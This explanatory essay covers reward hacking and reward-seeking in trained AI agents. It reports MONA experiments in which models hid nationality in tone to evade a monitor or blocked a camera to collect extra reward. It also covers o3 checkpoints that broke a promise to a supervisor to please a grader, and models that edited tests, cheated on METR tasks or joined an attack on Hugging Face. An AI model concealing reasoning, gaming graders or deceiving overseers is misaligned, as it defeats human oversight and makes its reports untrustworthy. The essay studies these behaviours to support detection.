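In the second experiment, a model had to rewrite each loan application without the applicant's nationality and then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that the rewarded answer matched nationality every time and the applicant's cash flow 70 per cent of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA model scored about 0.4 and the ordinarily trained model scored more, although a monitor that penalized mentions of nationality found almost none. The ordinarily trained model had learned to describe the same finances more harshly if the applicant was English than if she was Welsh. When the researchers changed only the nationality, that model's performance collapsed, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

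The monitor probably did not cause this concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still hid the information. They think the model already tended to leave nationality out before training.

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, used a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent should push one box into the hole, where the camera detects it and ends the episode. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and receive a reward of 2 instead of 1, less a small penalty for each step. The designers score this as 0, because they subtract 1 for the second box. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent pushed in one box. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at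 all, but some horizons still gave good results without hacking. In a version where blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons were safe.

These results are good evidence that the mechanism works, but the tasks are small. The two tasks with language models last only two steps each, and in the third, the researchers calculated the approval from a policy that already behaved as intended.

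*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the original contrast, then tested what happens when trained models give the approval. With the best calibrated of these models, the agent never hacked its reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent with perfect approval. The paper attributes the low figure to too little optimization. These were small pilot runs, and the gap may shrink with more training, but in these runs the agent avoided hacking largely because it achieved so little.

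### Who supplies the foresight

Many intended goals take years. A household may want its robot to keep the roof sound, prune a fruit tree for next autumn's harvest, or help a child learn to read. A one-step agent pursues such goals only as far as the person approving its steps can see how each step helps. MONA would probably never have found "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, because experts first took the move for a blunder.

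Designers could try to recover this lost ability by letting the overseer see the results before giving approval, but this can bring back the behavior that the short horizon was meant to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues tried a version of this with the loan applications. They had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used its result as approval for the rewritten text. The model again learned to hide the nationality in the text's tone, this time to steer the copy. If the overseer waits for the final outcome and passes it back as approval, the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning, even if the agent's horizon is short.

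Overseers are safer when they judge a step by whether they could complete the task from there themselves, or by how useful they expect the step to be. They can also ask a better judge, such as a research team or a prediction market, but this helps only if the people making the judgment want what the overseer wants. In a prediction market, traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high reward and bid up the price, and the overseer would then approve the trick without understanding it.

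The limit is therefore acceptable when a competent person can judge each step before seeing its result, and when a hidden failure would do more harm than missing a brilliant plan. Managing a household's medicines is a good example, because a pharmacist can approve each change. The limit is a poor choice for Go, where the reward is exact and surprising moves are welcome. It also works poorly if a single step can do serious damage, so designers need steps short enough for the overseer to assess. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems and prefer better monitoring for them.

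Competition makes developers less willing to accept the drawbacks of limiting how far ahead an agent cares. The programming agent trained in the ordinary way had the higher measured reward, so a developer without the separate tests would have chosen it.

### Signs that the limit has failed

Designers can test the horizon by offering the agent a choice between a little more reward now and much more after the horizon. An agent like BoMAI should always take an extra reward of 0.1 in the current episode over a reward of 1 at every step of the next. If it ever prefers the later reward once it understands the choice, the limit has failed. Passing the test doesn't prove that the limit works, because an agent that values later episodes may take the 0.1 if it expects the designers to switch it off for failing.

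A reward above the honest maximum is another sign. In the loan experiment, any average clearly above 0.4 meant that the model was using nationality. Designers of household robots rarely know the maximum, but they can ask someone who has never dealt with the robot to mark the same kitchen. If those marks are much lower than the usual teacher's, the robot may have learned to influence the teacher.

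Designers can also change one fact that should not matter, as the researchers did with nationality, and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. This works only if they suspect the right fact. A more general test is to replace the agent halfway through a task with a copy that has not had the same training. If the early steps contain a code that only the trained agent understands, the reward should fall. But in the loan experiment it also fell by about half for the MONA model, which had simply learned to make better decisions than the copy.

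Even a correctly limited agent can carry out a long plan by accident. If every step towards blocking the camera brought immediate reward, a one-step agent would take them all. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than deliberate search, because few harmful plans bring immediate reward at every step. They also give an example in which a one-step agent gets a total reward of 91 and a two-step agent gets −91. Designers therefore cannot assume that lengthening the horizon will improve the agent's work, and they have to repeat the tests each time they lengthen it.

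## Whether the results apply to trained AI systems

AIXI maximizes reward by definition, but developers don't write that definition into modern AI systems. They train a neural network, at first to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Wyeth and Hutter call this the primary training method for the most advanced systems, and add that reinforcement learning still plays an important role. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the network attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and the scores determine how the network changes. A network trained this way may or may not pursue reward afterward.

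### What reward does to a network

One common family of methods is called policy gradient. The network takes action $a$ after history $h$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable numbers. After an episode with total reward $R$, the simplest version changes these numbers, for each action taken, by

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid h)$$

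The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction that makes the action more likely after the same history, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A reward of 1 moves the network twice as far in that direction as a reward of 0.5.

The formula includes only actions that the network took. Suppose a household robot in training has a one-in-a-million chance per episode of pulling out its reward cable, and its training lasts 100,000 episodes. It has about a 90 per cent chance of never pulling out the cable, and in that case the reward it could have got that way has no effect on it. AIXI, by contrast, would estimate the value of pulling out the cable without having tried it.

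### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, who had earlier studied power-seeking in optimal agents, argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that this kind of training probably won't produce an agent that mainly wants reward. He counts an agent as a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. In his example, a trainer rewards an agent by pressing a button whenever the agent puts trash in a trash can.

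Turner starts from the premise that reward makes the behaviour that led to it more likely but does not by itself create a desire for reward. He assumes that an agent early in training is occupied with trash and cans, not the reward button, so training strengthens its tendency to put trash away. By the time the agent understands the button, it already has this goal and uses it to judge whether to press. Pressing would train it to press more and put away less trash, so it doesn't press. Turner concludes that such agents may care somewhat about reward, but not primarily.

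One objection is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner replied that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches the only red object, training selects equally for a desire for reward and a desire for red objects. Another objection is based on theorems that certain learning methods converge to the policy with the most reward. Those theorems assume thorough exploration, but an agent that tried every action in the real world would soon destroy itself.

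Turner accepted that AIXI would take control of its reward but saw no practical lesson in this, because he knew of no real system that approaches AIXI as reinforcement learning improves it. His view is compatible with Genewein and colleagues' treatment of AIXI as a limit of machine intelligence, since a network could come close to AIXI's ability without acquiring its motive to take control of the reward.

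### The case that training selects for attention to reward

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano commented on the essay that once a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more than trying to complete the task. Suppose the grader rewards what the designers intended on 95 of 100 tasks and something else on the other five. An agent that always does the intended task earns 95, while one that works out what the grader rewards can earn 100. Turner's example of the red object depends on reward and task coinciding perfectly, which Christiano called an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden added that they hardly ever coincide when people rate the work, because an agent can almost always earn slightly more reward by considering what will please the rater.

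Steven Byrnes, another commenter, defended the weaker claim that an agent will not *necessarily* seek reward. If reward and task completion go together in its early experience, it may come to want either or both. An agent that wants to complete tasks and already understands its situation might avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Training also will not necessarily produce the way of thinking that earns slightly more reward, because training methods favour some solutions for other reasons, such as simplicity.

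Turner's argument refutes the claim that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers by definition. For language models, its weakest premise is that a model starts thinking about reward late, since a model trained on human text has read about graders, tests and cheating before it receives its first reward. Turner acknowledged that he had not analysed this case. He also allowed that training on many different tasks might reinforce thinking about reward, because such thinking helps with all of them, while a trick for one task helps only with that task. If Christiano is right, a model's attention to its grader should grow as reinforcement learning continues.

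Good behaviour in training cannot show which motive an AI system has. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) points out that a desire for reward, a set of learned habits and an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all lead to behaviour that training favours. To tell these motives apart, researchers need situations in which they lead to different actions.

### Three explanations for the same trick

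The robot that shut its dirty dishes in a cupboard might have done so for any of three reasons:

- **Pursuit of reward.** It expected the teacher to give full marks for bare worktops.
- **Pursuit of a learned stand-in.** Bare worktops had accompanied high marks in training, and it now aims for bare worktops.
- **Misreading of the task.** It took "tidy the kitchen" to mean "clear the worktops".

Each explanation suggests a remedy that would fail under the others. A robot that misread the task should stop once its owner explains what she meant. A robot that pursues reward should stop when it learns that the teacher now looks in the cupboard, even if nobody repeats the instruction. A robot that wants bare worktops for their own sake would have no reason to stop after learning either.

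### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, used this idea to test language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They changed that belief by training the model further on invented articles, memos and textbooks, rather than simply stating it in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise such a statement as a test.

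They first implanted beliefs about harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. In early trials, the models assumed that one party's preference was shared by others. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured a certain style and concluded that the leadership must favour it too. The researchers therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader $G$ preferred style $f$ and the developer $D$ the opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses style $f$, the measure is

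$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

A model that ignores both parties scores about 0, one that always follows the grader scores 1, and one that always follows the developer scores −1.

They applied the method to four checkpoints of OpenAI's model o3, which are copies saved at different stages of reinforcement learning. The training was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the models increasingly followed the grader when it conflicted with users, developers or an invented European law. The models' preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on two other sets of tasks.

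The next experiment concerned honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then complete its programming task only by using it. In one condition the model had learned that the grader rewards completing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and in the other it had learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
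|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were about 68 times as high in the first condition as in the second for the late checkpoint, and about twice as high for the early one. The pattern was similar in a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify reports.

This is the best evidence so far for pursuit of reward. A model with a learned desire to finish tasks would have broken its promise at a similar rate in both conditions. Misreading is also an unlikely explanation, because the task and the promise were the same, and the model acknowledged the deception in some of its written reasoning. The growth during training also matches what Christiano's argument predicts. However, the late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before the researchers changed its beliefs, so the new documents did not make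 it dishonest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty lowered the rate.

The method also picked out models known to exploit their graders. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. On one style choice, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version that edited tests. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so at least gpt-oss-120b seems to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

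None of this quite meets Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. Breaking the promise both completed the task and pleased the grader, so the model never had to choose between them. In a test closer to that definition, researchers asked a model for an odd number, while stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. The model answered 4. The researchers selected that example for its clarity. Across their tests of this kind, two o3 checkpoints acted to please the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of cases.

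Højmark and colleagues also caution that the trend comes from a single training run, that most tasks were short, and that the added training may have changed more than the intended beliefs. They add that a result of zero would be hard to interpret, because models do not always recall an implanted belief during a task.

### A measurement that depends on how cheating counts

Cheating can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It counts a model as cheating if the model exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software.

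| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measure of the model's abilities. In some cases the model extracted hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. It may have been pursuing a high score, or it may have learned a habit of making tests pass by any available means. METR did not change the model's beliefs about the scorer, so its results cannot show which explanation is right. Some of the cheating may have happened because the model misread the task, since METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of a task influence how often models cheat. But misreading is a poor explanation where the task clearly ruled out the strategy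 the model used.

METR and Redwood Research found that the AI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 most often joined the attack to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, as Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. This suggests that the agents were pursuing a score rather than misreading the task, but it does not show whether they valued the score for its own sake.

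A model can also pursue reward and misjudge what earns it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies models that reason about how people test and grade them. In an example OpenAI published, a model correctly recognizes a test of its alignment but concludes that the test rewards obeying every instruction, when the model was meant to refuse the dangerous ones.

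### What reduced the behaviour

In the promise experiment, the belief that the grader rewards honesty reduced cheating to 9 per cent. Developers cannot rely on this, because the model may cheat again as soon as it believes that nobody is checking for honesty. Ordinary training against bad behaviour has the same weakness, because it can teach a model what the grader now rewards without changing the model's motive. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training against deception carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

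Another method, inoculation prompting, is a partial remedy. Developers tell the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, so that using it no longer means disobeying them. This reduces the risk that a model which learns to cheat on tests also learns to misbehave elsewhere, but later work found that it can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations. It also doesn't stop the model from using the exploit during training.

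Developers can also look for signs inside the network. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found signs of grader awareness in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which suggests that the model was using what it knew about the grader. However, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) notes that awareness of a grader is not direct evidence of reward-seeking.

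### Discounting and episodes in language models

For a language model, an episode is usually one answer, or one task with all the commands and results it involves. Often the grader gives a single reward $R$ at the end, on token $T$. With a discount factor $\gamma$, training credits the token at position $t$ with

$$G_t=\gamma^{\,T-t}R$$

At $\gamma=0.99$, the first token of a 1,000-token answer receives about 0.00004 of the reward, although it may have set the direction of the whole answer. Developers therefore commonly set $\gamma$ to 1, which gives every token full credit. A lower value would also favour short answers. At $\gamma=0.999$, the first token of a correct 500-token answer gets about 65 per cent more credit than the first token of a correct 1,000-token answer.

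Training normally gives no weight to rewards from later episodes. BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room, also gives them no weight, but it has this time preference by definition. For a trained network, $\gamma$ and the episode length determine only which actions training strengthens.

The finished model may therefore care about more than the current episode. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that value the grader's approval for its own sake from models that seek it to protect another goal, for example by avoiding changes to that goal. A model of the second kind would behave well in every episode because it cares about what happens after training ends. It could earn the same rewards as a model that cared only about the current episode, so designers cannot rely on short episodes to prevent long-term goals.

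Researchers have asked language models to choose between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later, as economists ask people to do. The answers may only imitate what people write about money, so they do not establish how a model weighs its own later rewards. No published experiment seems to have measured that from behaviour. METR's time horizon measures how long a task a model can complete, not how much weight the model gives to later rewards.

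Researchers could perhaps adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues to measure a model's time horizon. They could make one copy of the model believe that extra work now will raise its score after one further task, another copy after ten, and a third after a hundred, then compare how much extra work each copy does. If the copies did no extra work for rewards beyond the current task, the model would have the limited horizon that its training suggests.

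### Which results carry over

Some of the theory describes what a reward maximizer would do, and some describes what rewards can express or teach, regardless of the kind of agent that receives them.

| Result | What it requires | Does it apply to a trained network? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes control of its reward channel | An agent that maximizes received reward | As far as the network pursues reward |
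| A better date or a change of mind leads to endless delay | An agent that plans by adding up weighted rewards | Unknown, since nobody has measured the weights |
| Missing probability acts like death | Predictions that add up to less than one | No, because a language model's next-token probabilities add up to one |
| A capable agent avoids shutdown to keep its options open | An agent that pursues some goal very well | Possibly, even if the goal is a learned stand-in |
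| Some goals have no reward based on the current state alone | Nothing about the agent's motives | Yes |
| A corrupted reward can leave the true one undetermined | No other source of information | Yes |
| Rare rewards teach little | Nothing about the agent's motives | Yes |
| The best reward may differ from the designers' goal | A learner with limited abilities | Yes, more than to AIXI |

Where zero lies on the reward scale can matter for a trained network, even though missing probability does not. If a network gets one reward per episode, adding a constant to every reward leaves the expected change in the network the same. If it gets a reward at each step and can end the episode early, the constant matters. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, each step gives a reward of −0.01, and success adds 1. A network that succeeds 30 per cent of the time averages 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, while one that gives up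 at once gets 0, so training favours giving up. This can happen even if the network does not have reward as a goal.

Likewise, if the teacher gives full marks for bare worktops, training strengthens whatever behaviour produced them, including hiding the dirty dishes. So developers would have to check the results just as much if they rewarded the robot with measurements from the world, as Silver and Sutton propose. Turner's argument is more reassuring about the cable. A robot that has never interfered with it and does not pursue reward has no reward-seeking motive to start, but the late o3 checkpoint suggests that developers should test for that motive throughout training.
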